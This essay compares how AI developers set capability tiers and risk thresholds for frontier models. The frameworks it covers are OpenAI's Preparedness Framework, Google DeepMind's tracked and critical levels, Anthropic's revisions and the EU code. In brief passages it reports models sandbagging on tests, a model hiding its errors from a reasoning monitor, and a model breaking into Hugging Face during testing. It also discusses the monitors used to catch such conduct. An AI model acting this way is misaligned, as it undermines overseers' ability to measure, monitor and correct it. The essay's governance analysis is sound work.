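The 2025 version has no second grade. OpenAI called rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model flawed, and now assesses how well each safeguard works instead. One likely flaw is that a model trained to refuse will score badly on such a test even if a jailbreak would restore its full ability. Without a second grade, OpenAI no longer needed "medium" as a target. It dropped "low" and "medium" because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. It said the remaining two thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". High requires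 safeguards before deployment, and Critical also requires them during development.

When OpenAI reduced its four levels, it removed only one of the three boundaries between them, the one between low and medium. That boundary had no consequences under the 2023 rules, because OpenAI could release a model at either level. The public did lose some information, because the old levels could show a model's progress before it needed any safeguards.

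OpenAI also changed what the levels meant, which may have mattered more. In 2023, a model reached the high level for biology if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat. Since 2025, High has covered only help to novices with known threats. Helping an expert develop a novel threat now counts only towards Critical, and only if the threat is highly dangerous. In cybersecurity, one of the criteria for reaching Critical became easier to meet. The old definition required working exploits across all software projects, and the new one requires them in many hardened critical systems.

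Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing a high-risk one with appropriate precautions. Part of this difference is labelling, since the old limit applied to the model with its safeguards and the new label applies to the model without them. But the standard for release also changed, from a test result of medium or below to a judgment by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

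### The argument for few tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a more general case for setting thresholds in advance. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It argues that protections against severe threats can take a long time to prepare, and that without predefined thresholds, safety decisions become more ad hoc and developers are harder to hold to account.

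The forum prefers to define thresholds by capability because the alternatives are worse in practice. Computing power is easy to measure, but a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. Estimated risk is the most direct measure, and aviation regulators set limits on the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. But those regulators have historical data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, and AI developers have neither for their models.

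These are reasons to use capability thresholds, not reasons to use only a few. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) even notes that several companies use multiple levels so that they act well before a risk becomes intolerable. Neither OpenAI nor the forum gives a complete argument for few tiers, but one can be reconstructed from their reasons:

- A framework needs a new tier only where the required action changes.
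- Capability tests are too imprecise to support finer distinctions.
- Outsiders can check a few public thresholds more easily than many.
- A tier sets only a minimum, so a developer can do more for a model that needs it.

### Actions and test scores

If a developer would treat two models identically, putting them in different tiers has no benefit and creates another boundary to argue about. A developer with only two sets of safeguards, for example, has little use for five tiers. Safeguards take a lot of work to design and test, and OpenAI expects most deployments to rely mainly on existing ones.

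But many safeguards come in degrees. A developer can make a filter stricter, check customers' identities more thoroughly or monitor more of a model's activity, and the right setting may change long before a model reaches the next threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an example from August 2026, when OpenAI required monitoring for any model of "Sol capability or higher" during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools. If the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

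GPT-5.6 Sol is in the High tier, but so are weaker models that this rule does not cover. OpenAI therefore changed the required action at a point where its framework has no threshold. If tiers should be divided wherever the required action changes, the framework should have had a threshold there. A supporter of coarse tiers could answer that OpenAI needed to move quickly and should not have to rewrite its framework each time it adds a precaution.

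The claim that tests are imprecise depends partly on evidence about their accuracy, but developers already concede much of it. The Frontier Model Forum says a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed its members' broadly shared biology threshold, which concerns significant help to people with limited scientific expertise. Each developer must also judge for itself what "significant" means.

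Test imprecision is a weaker argument for few tiers than it first appears. Suppose that models' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that a test can be wrong by up to 5 points either way. With one threshold in the middle, 10% of models are close enough to it to be put in the wrong tier, and with four well-spaced thresholds this rises to 40%. But each mistake matters less when there are more tiers, because neighbouring tiers have more similar requirements. And an imprecise test can still separate models that are far apart, as GPT-5.3-Codex and Sol were on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

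### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's Critical threshold gives outsiders something definite to check. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached that threshold. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, and in late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it also rates Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still took its definition of Critical from the April 2025 version of the framework, so outsiders can see that the expected update did not arrive in time.

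It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its firmer commitment to halt development at Critical until it had specified safeguards. It paused many Astra workloads in August, and its announcement of the designation included a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. Outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether those safeguards were sufficient or whether OpenAI specified them early enough. OpenAI can also change the threshold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds, many of which dated from 2023.

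Vague wording makes checking harder still. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports a criticism of the early frameworks, that reasonable observers could disagree about what OpenAI meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. It contrasts this with a British government recommendation that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 definition of High still refers to "meaningful" assistance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also calls the High cyber threshold vague and says it is very unclear how much assurance about safeguards would be enough.

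These criticisms are mostly about unclear thresholds, and adding more unclear thresholds would not help. A small number of thresholds is easier to check, since each one needs its own threat model, tests and explanation. But outsiders also need the evidence to do that checking. OpenAI has committed to publishing its test results and its reasons for deploying a major model, along with the safeguards for any model beyond High, but it may summarise or redact this information.

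OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* has since proposed a series of capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* attributes the proposal to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. They suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A single number would be easier to compare across companies than a description of hacking ability. But perplexity measures general ability, so two models with the same score could still differ in how much they help an attacker.

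### A minimum that developers can exceed

Supporters of coarse tiers can accept that models in a tier differ, because the tier doesn't determine the whole response. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's actual capability as well as its tier. In November 2026, OpenAI said it checks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. It also said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The original Astra was already in the top tier, so GPT-6.1 Astra can't have been held back for reaching a higher one.

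This flexibility weakens the argument from checkability. Outsiders can check whether a developer met the published minimum, but if the minimum is too low for the strongest models, their safety depends on extra measures that the developer never promised. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's advisory group and can make decisions without the group. Commercial pressure also discourages voluntary extra measures. In its proposal for shared standards, OpenAI says that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often doesn't know whether other companies follow comparable standards.

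### One safeguard across a wide tier

A safeguard adequate for the weakest model in a tier may be inadequate for the strongest. In a hypothetical tier, people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse each model. For a model at the tier's threshold, each attempt that gets past the safeguards causes 1 unit of expected harm. Without safeguards, misuse of that model would cause 1,000 units a year. The developer considers this unacceptable, so it requires a safeguard that stops 95% of attempts.

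| Model | Expected harm per successful attempt | Attempts stopped | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 0.95 | None | 950 |
| At the bottom of the tier | 1 | 95% | 50 |
| In the middle of the tier | 10 | 95% | 500 |
| At the top of the tier | 20 | 95% | 1,000 |

With the weakest model in the tier, 50 attempts succeed and cause 50 units of harm, well within the limit. With the strongest, 50 attempts still succeed, but each causes twenty times as much harm. The total is 1,000 units, as much as the weakest model would cause with no safeguard. The safeguard works equally well on both models, but by the developer's own standard it is inadequate for the strongest.

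The example gives a rule for how wide a tier can be. Let *s* be the share of attempts that get past the safeguard, and *g* the ratio of harm per successful attempt between the strongest and weakest models in the tier. The strongest model stays within the limit only if *s* × *g* is at most 1. A safeguard that stops 90% of attempts can cover a tenfold range, and one that stops 99% can cover a hundredfold range. But if people with a working jailbreak make 10% of the attempts, the safeguard can't cover more than a tenfold range, even if it stops everyone else. The range is narrower still if stronger models attract more attempts.

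A developer could address this by designing safeguards for the strongest model expected in the tier. Holding that model to 50 units would require stopping 99.75% of attempts, and the same safeguard would leave 2.5 units for the weakest model. GPT-6.1 Terra is a real example of applying a stronger model's safeguards to a weaker one. Help Net Security reports that Terra keeps the protections OpenAI built for Astra, which OpenAI still recommends over Terra for the most complex coding tasks. Terra may still need those protections because it costs a tenth as much per token as Astra, so an attacker could afford many more attempts.

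If a developer designs its filters for the strongest model in a tier, they will probably block more legitimate security work on weaker models, which pose less danger. In a tier with no upper limit, such as Critical, nobody knows how capable the strongest model will be. The developer would have to choose a limit, such as a stated test result, and reassess its safeguards when a model exceeds it. That would work, but the limit would be much like another threshold.

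OpenAI's framework is more flexible. It requires OpenAI to do a new assessment of every frontier model it plans to release, and of any update with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. If the assessment is accurate, it should reveal when a safeguard has become too weak. A developer can also learn from misuse after release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and that a company can withdraw a model it hosts itself. Withdrawing a model after misuse is a reasonable defence against many cyber attacks, but a poor one if the first successful misuse is a catastrophe or if someone has stolen the weights.

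### Models just under a threshold

The table also shows an edge effect, where a tiny difference in capability produces a large difference in requirements. The model just below the threshold causes 19 times as much harm as the slightly more capable model just above it. Real differences should be smaller, because developers also put some safeguards on models below their thresholds. But a model's exemption can also cover new versions made from it. When OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model below High, or trains a smaller model from it, it ordinarily requires no additional measures for the new version unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability.

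Developers can reduce the edge effect by acting early. OpenAI's policy is to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. It did this with Astra in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary High rating for similar reasons.

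A safety margin makes the edge effect less dangerous but does not remove it. If the developer in the example acted at 0.8 units of harm per successful attempt, the worst unprotected model would cause just under 800 units a year instead of just under 1,000, but harm would still drop sharply at 0.8. More tiers would make each drop smaller. With only a few tiers, the thresholds have to be low enough that models just below them are tolerable.

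### Reasons to stay below a threshold

A threshold also gives developers a reason to keep models below it. This can be good, as when a developer removes dangerous knowledge from the training data. But a developer could also test a model half-heartedly, or the model could deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Coarse tiers may strengthen this incentive because so much depends on each threshold. The higher security standards that OpenAI adopted in August 2026 caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security.

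OpenAI's testing rules address both problems. The elicitation requirements are meant to rule out half-hearted tests. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI plans to use methods that overcome the sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 also counts against the worry, since it rated models High as a precaution and accepted the burdens of a Critical rating for Astra.

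That record covers only the models that OpenAI placed above a threshold. If weak testing had kept another model below a threshold, the public would probably not know. Independent testers could find such a model, but OpenAI promises to use them for capability tests only when it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and when suitable testers are available.

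## The case for more tiers and graded responses within them

In April 2026, a year after OpenAI cut its levels from four to two, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below some of its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in a note added that month to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new levels should help the company spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. A developer can also keep its existing tiers and vary its response within them, by retesting a model as it improves or by giving different users different safeguards.

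### Google DeepMind's lower tier

One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other covers a model's ability to escape human oversight.

| Domain | TCL | Matching CCL |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift in reference scenarios, creating a material risk of attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm | Gives the same actors uplift in reference scenarios, with additional expected harm at severe scale |
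| Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Has enough situational awareness (the ability to discover and use details of its deployment setting) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control | Has already sped up AI development well beyond its historical rate; or can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |

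In the weapons row, the actors and the kind of help are the same at both levels, and only the scale of the harm changes. In the other row, the TCL and the CCLs describe different abilities, so a model could greatly speed up AI research without being good at hiding anything.

A TCL triggers a lighter version of the process for a CCL. At either level, Google DeepMind develops safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and releases the model only after an internal governance body finds that risk acceptable. At a CCL, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. The company recommends a level of security for model weights at each CCL, but not at either of the two TCLs.

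For the stealth TCL, Google DeepMind can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies that misalignment would require, even if its safeguards would not stop a model that had them. It must repeat this assessment periodically and include high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google DeepMind adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

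A review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the TCLs good practice and suggests that other companies consider something similar. Earlier versions of the framework required little until a model was close to enabling severe harm, because they tied safeguards mainly to the CCLs.

The TCLs divide the range below the CCLs but leave the open-ended tiers above the CCLs as wide as before. Google DeepMind also has no TCL for cyber attacks, the domain in which OpenAI's models differed most within a tier, though Google DeepMind says it may add TCLs for other risks as its threat models develop.

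### Anthropic's splits and revisions

Anthropic made its divisions higher up the scale. In March 2025 it set out which thresholds would require more than its ASL-3 safeguards, the strongest it had specified in detail. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons, separating these models from those for which ASL-3 would be enough.

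The same update split the threshold for AI research into one for automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress. A company might automate its junior researchers' work without progressing much faster if, for instance, it is short of computing power. A single threshold would have put that company in the same tier as one whose models were improving much faster than before.

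Each new threshold needed its own response. If a model had passed the lower research threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, before any model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The trigger was a comparison with an earlier model, so the response could grow within a tier.

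Anthropic's 2026 rewrite divided the weapons range by whether a weapon is known or novel, which can change where a model is placed. For example, a model that helped a state programme produce a known weapon more efficiently might have crossed the 2025 threshold, but it would not reach CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

The May 2026 revision of CB-2 added no tier. Its stated aim was to track the threat better, which suggests that the previous wording wrongly included or excluded some models. The revision also refined how Anthropic reports on the risks of individual models between its regular reports.

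### Catching growth between thresholds

However many thresholds a developer sets, a model can improve a good deal without crossing one. Google DeepMind's procedure for later versions of a model deals with some of this growth. The company counts versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. The procedure works as follows:

1. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff carry out a full critical capability assessment. Its core is a set of early-warning evaluations, which test for the specific threats behind each TCL and CCL.
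2. After further training produces a new version, staff check for a material capability change. They look at the version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks.
3. If the version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, they ask whether the gain could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the model's risk. They may run lighter early-warning tests to help them decide. If it could, the version needs a new full assessment.
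4. If the version reaches an alert threshold, which the company sets slightly below a CCL, staff and, where needed, outside experts judge how close it is to the CCL and how much risk it poses.
5. The company then makes a response plan. Usually the plan consists mainly of safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the company may reset the alert threshold instead.

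The third step allows the procedure to catch capability growth within a tier. It depends on the company's reasons for accepting the risk, and a better model can undermine those reasons without crossing a threshold. If a model is past the cyber CCL and its safety case assumes that it cannot complete long attacks unaided, a new version that can would need a new assessment, even though the model was already in the top tier.

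Staff compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so they eventually catch a series of small gains. In a hypothetical series, each version scores 8% higher than the one before, and the company treats a gain of 20% as material. The third new version would score 26% higher than the last assessed one, so staff would order a new assessment. If they compared each version only with its predecessor, they would never order one, even after ten steps had more than doubled the score.

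The check's general benchmarks may miss a narrow improvement in a dangerous skill, although staff could suspect one if they knew the version had been trained for security work. The check is also designed to detect gains in capability, so it might miss a version that was no more capable but refused far less. The difference in refusals between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how large such a change can be. Google DeepMind might still catch such a version when it reviews residual risk before release. The company gives no figure for a "material" change, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the check consistently.

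Alert thresholds give warning that a model is nearing the next critical capability level (CCL), so they don't help in the top tier, which has no CCL above it. It is reasonable for a company to reset a threshold if a model passes the tests but experts still find it well short of the dangerous ability, because this means the tests were too easy. But if the company repeatedly resets thresholds without finding harder tests, it could use up the safety margin.

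### Different safeguards for different users

Developers also grade their response by user, keeping the model in one tier but removing some safeguards for people they have vetted. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, and Google does it through its Fairwind programme. Google announced Fairwind for governments and trusted partners on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026).

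| Developer | Users | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ordinary users | GPT-5.6 Sol with filters on requests and answers |
| OpenAI | Security professionals approved for Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters |
| OpenAI | Vetted security customers | GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less |
| Google | Fairwind defenders and Google's internal teams | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails |
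| Google | Paying developers and top-tier subscribers, at a later date | Gemini 4 Argon with guardrails |

Google is still using feedback from early testers to adjust the guardrails for the public version of Argon, its newest frontier model, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). The first group of users therefore helps set the safeguards for the next.

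NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that more than 650 partners have joined the programme. The first places went to government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access to the model only to their own cybersecurity, incident-response and penetration-testing teams. They must track how those teams use it and may not share or resell access. They may use the model for tasks that would also help an attacker, such as analysing malware or simulating an authorised attack, but only for defence or academic research.

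Anthropic explained the reasoning behind this kind of scheme in October 2024, when it was planning its own tiered access. It would vet partners for trustworthiness and for how beneficial their intended use was, and this vetting would compensate for the safeguards Anthropic had to relax for their work.

Vetting applicants for an unfiltered model has to stop about as large a share of attackers as the filters would. If 100 attackers try to misuse a public model and its filters stop 99 of them, one succeeds. If the same 100 apply for the unfiltered version, the developer has to turn away 99 to get the same result. In practice far fewer would apply, because most would expect to fail a background check. But a serious attacker has more to gain from the unfiltered version, and could steal a defender's account instead of applying. Google's requirement that partners use phishing-resistant login methods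 addresses the risk of account theft.

User tiers account for who is using a model, which capability tiers leave out. A hospital's security team and an anonymous account holder pose different risks with the same model, and a safeguard strict enough for the account holder would stop much of the team's legitimate work. User tiers do much less to prevent harm that the model causes by itself. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, so no rule about outside customers would have stopped it. Google also gives its own staff the unguarded version of Argon, and relies on monitors that watch the model's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary.

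### Risk tiers in the EU code

The European Union's guidance for the most advanced models includes tiers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code was published on 10 July 2025, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that sign the voluntary code can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following it.

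The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk they identify, with some exceptions. They must define the tiers by capability, and can add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Signatories must also outline the safeguards each tier would need, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached.

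The code requires a company to have a tier that none of its models has reached, so the company can't leave its strongest model in the last tier it has defined. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tier above Critical, which Astra has reached for cyber attacks. To satisfy the code, OpenAI would need to add a cyber tier above Critical, either in the framework or in its separate document explaining how it complies with European and Californian law.

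Signatories must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people might get around or switch off. The code does not specify the margin's size, and Anthropic's experience shows why setting a number would be difficult. An early version of its policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between tests, to allow for growth in the model. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. The company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

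Other parts of the chapter call for responses within a tier. Companies run lighter tests at chosen trigger points, such as growth in the number of users or in the computing power available to the model when it runs. Their reports to the EU's AI Office describe how the versions on the market differ in safeguards and risk, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A company with only two tiers could meet all these requirements, as long as its model had not reached the upper one. The code therefore supports graded responses more clearly than it supports many tiers.

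### Tiers that take account of users and surroundings

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on the meeting in *Risk Tiers*, which defines a tier by expected harm. A model's dangerous abilities are one input. Others include how skilled the likely attackers are and how well they could get past the safeguards or steal the weights. Caputo and colleagues expect governments would have to supply some of this information, because AI companies are badly placed to survey malicious groups.

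Under this approach, a model can change tier while its abilities stay the same. Caputo and colleagues say that a skilled new malicious group or a new jailbreaking technique could push a released model into a higher tier, and its developer would then have to add safeguards to bring the risk back down. A tier based on capability would stay the same, even though the jailbreak could matter more to risk than a generation of improvement in the model.

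They recommend reclassifying systems throughout their life, starting with a forecast before training begins. They also want a margin around each threshold proportional to the measurement error, with larger margins in higher tiers, where a mistake does more harm. Once a model is in a tier, they say, a regulator could prescribe its safeguards, or the developer could choose any combination that reduces the risk to an acceptable level. They think prescription may work better while the science is immature and regulators don't trust companies to weigh cost against risk.

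Tiers of this kind would group models directly by harm, so models in the same tier would vary less in risk. But placing a model would require estimating its harm first, and the Frontier Model Forum favours capability thresholds because those estimates are so poor. To allow for this, Caputo and colleagues would use numerical estimates where possible, representative scenarios where they are not, and capability tiers where neither works. Outsiders would also find it harder to check a model's placement, since some of the evidence about attackers would have to stay secret.

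### More edges, smaller drops

One objection to adding tiers is that every new threshold repeats the edge effect. The table shows the size of this drawback when two thresholds are added to the earlier example, one below the original and one above it. The example assumes 1,000 attempts a year to misuse each model, and its original threshold is 1 unit of harm per successful attempt.

| Harm per successful attempt | Attempts stopped, one threshold | Expected harm per year | Attempts stopped, three thresholds | Expected harm per year |
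|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | None | Up to 200 | None | Up to 200 |
| 0.2 to 1 | None | 200 to 1,000 | 75% | 50 to 250 |
| 1 to 5 | 95% | 50 to 250 | 95% | 50 to 250 |
| 5 to 20 | 95% | 250 to 1,000 | 99% | 50 to 200 |

The single threshold produces one drop in expected harm, from about 1,000 to 50. Three thresholds produce three smaller drops, the largest from 250 to 50. With three thresholds, the most dangerous model in the table, at 20 units per successful attempt, causes a fifth as much harm as it does with one. Testers' mistakes also do less harm. A model wrongly placed below the top threshold causes about 250 units instead of 50, while the same mistake with a single threshold leads to about 1,000.

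The objection is right that more tiers create more edges, but in this example each edge matters less. The improvement depends on the developer having safeguards of several strengths, because a new tier without a stronger safeguard would only change the model's label. If people with a working jailbreak make 5% of the attempts, filters can stop at most 95%, so the developer can't meet the top tier's 99% requirement with filters alone. It would need a different kind of response for that tier, such as limiting the model to vetted users.

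### Telling significant harm from severe harm

More tiers are also of little use if testers can't tell which one a model belongs in. The GovAI review points out that Google DeepMind's levels for CBRN weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that the framework does not explain how the two differ in practice. OpenAI's framework at least gives figures for severe harm.

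Even with figures, testing might not separate the two levels. A test can show that a model helps someone through a technical step, but the same step may be part of a small attack or a large one. Attacks of the same kind also vary in how much harm they do. Suppose a model would lead to ten extra attacks over some period, each with a one-in-fifty chance of causing severe harm. Most of the attacks would fit the TCL, but the model would also add 0.2 expected severe attacks, which could be enough to meet the CCL's standard of "additional expected harm".

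Google DeepMind could reduce the problem by choosing different reference scenarios for the two levels. If a severe attack requires tasks that a smaller one does not, testers could check whether the model helps with those tasks. Where the answer remained unclear, the company could cautiously assume that the model had reached the CCL and write a safety case. But if most cases were unclear, the TCL would rarely determine the company's response. It would then work much like an alert threshold, prompting the company to prepare for the CCL, which would still be useful but less than the separate tier the company describes.

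The stealth TCL avoids this problem because it measures a different ability from the CCLs above it. According to the GovAI review, its definition is vague and nobody outside the company knows which tests would decide whether a model has reached it, although this is arguably the most important TCL to get right. The definition does settle some cases, because a model reaches the TCL when the company "cannot rule out" a significant loss of control. If a model had shown that it could hide its errors from a monitor reading its reasoning, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to, the company would struggle to rule out such a loss.

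### Moving a threshold as models approach it

Developers tend to revise thresholds when their models get close to them, which can look like a way to avoid the consequences. Anthropic's research threshold is the clearest case. In February 2026, the company conceded that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that contained it. Anthropic said that its April clarification of the new threshold did not significantly change the policy's substance. But researchers' productivity could well double before overall progress does, so the clarification would seem to raise the threshold to a reader who had taken it to mean productivity.

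Google DeepMind's new tier can be read similarly. Flynn and colleagues describe earlier, exploratory CCLs for instrumental reasoning, which they explain as a model starting to think deceptively. In version 3.1, instrumental reasoning appears in the definition of the stealth TCL, where it does not require a safety case.

Developers also have good reasons to revise a threshold late. They wrote many of their early definitions years before any model came close to meeting them, and they learn most about what an ability involves once a model begins to have it. Some revisions have made the rules stricter. OpenAI's 2025 update made one of the criteria for Critical cyber capability easier to meet, and Google DeepMind raised the recommended security for its CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs in the same update that introduced the TCLs.

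To tell whether a company has corrected its framework or loosened it, an outsider would need to know whether the company's current models face weaker requirements after the change. A developer could show this by assessing its strongest model under both the old and the new wording and publishing both results. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, which let readers compare the wording but not the results. The EU code requires signatories to explain how and why they changed a framework, and to send the unredacted text to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. They must also confirm the framework at least two weeks before they put a model on the market. A company may already have its test results by then, so the deadline does not stop it from moving a threshold after seeing them.

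## The case for continuous risk estimates

Even a framework with many thresholds turns a model's test results into a label. A developer could estimate how much harm each model is likely to cause and publish that figure in place of the label or next to it. Part of the case for doing so comes from medical statistics, where researchers have long debated the effects of dividing a continuous measurement into groups.

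### What a cut-off discards

Researchers often split a measurement such as blood pressure into "high" and "normal". The medical statisticians Douglas Altman and Patrick Royston criticised this habit in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (2006). The split treats patients just above and just below the cut-off as very different, and all patients on the same side as alike. It also hides the shape of the relationship between the measurement and the outcome. They noted that splitting at the median reduces a study's statistical power as much as discarding a third of its data would.

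A short calculation shows where a figure of about that size comes from. Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution, and someone replaces each value with +1 if it is above the median and −1 if it is below. The correlation between the measurement and the label is then √(2/π), or about 0.80. Squaring this shows that the label preserves 64% of the variance and loses the other 36%. If only a tenth of cases pass the cut-off, the label preserves 34%. A capability threshold that only the strongest models pass is more like this last case.

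Adding tiers quickly recovers the lost information. The table shows the most information a set of tiers can preserve when the values follow a bell curve and the thresholds are placed optimally.

| Number of tiers | Share of variance preserved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |

On these assumptions, replacing five tiers with a continuous figure would gain only another 8%. The statistical argument is therefore strong against two tiers but fairly weak against five. Developers would do worse than the table shows, though, because they don't know where the best thresholds are. Expected harm also probably has a long upper tail, so a bell curve more plausibly describes its logarithm than it describes expected harm itself.

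Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei warned in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (2006) that choosing the cut-off that best separates the available data leads to serious bias, because part of the separation is due to chance. A developer would make the same mistake if it set a threshold where its existing models seem to divide most neatly, and its next few models would probably not divide as well.

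Both papers are about data analysis, where a researcher doesn't have to make a yes-or-no decision about each patient. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, so it needs a cut-off somewhere, but it can choose when to apply it. If it applies the cut-off early, to capability alone, it discards information that it could have combined with what it knows about safeguards and users. It loses much less information by combining everything first and applying the cut-off at the end.

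### How risk matrices misrank

A risk matrix is a table with bands of likelihood on one side, bands of severity on the other and a rating in each cell. Many organisations use one when they can't put a single number on a risk. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

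A hypothetical matrix for yearly damage from cyber attacks shows how this happens.

| Likelihood per year | Damage under $10 million | $10 million to $1 billion | Over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

A 1.1% chance of $11 million in damage and a 9% chance of $900 million both belong in the middle cell, so both are rated "medium". But the expected damage is about $120,000 in the first case and $81 million in the second, about 670 times as much. Cox called this range compression.

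The matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. An 11% chance of $11 million in damage is "high", although the expected damage is $1.2 million. The expected damage from the "medium" risk, with a 9% chance of $900 million, is 67 times as large. Cox showed that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. Misuse of AI probably follows this pattern, since minor fraud is common and mass-casualty attacks are very rare.

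Developers define most capability tiers by what a model can do, so the tiers are not risk matrices. But Google DeepMind's two levels for weapons uplift also depend on a band of severity, which can make a model as hard to place as the hazards Cox describes in the cells of a risk matrix.

### Limits on risk

A developer that estimates risk can also state how much of it is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold and contrast it with a capability threshold. For example, they suggest that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold does not directly specify a likelihood or an amount of damage. They observe that companies have adopted capability thresholds without making it clear whether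 these keep risk to an acceptable level.

Other industries do publish such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two British figures, regulators can apply other criteria, such as whether the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

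Koessler and colleagues describe two uses for a risk threshold. In most industries, a company estimates the risk of a decision and compares it with the limit. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. US nuclear regulators have also used risk thresholds indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate. For AI, the indirect use would go as follows:

1. A regulator or company decides which scenarios are in scope and how much risk is acceptable.
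2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the routes from a model's abilities to harm.
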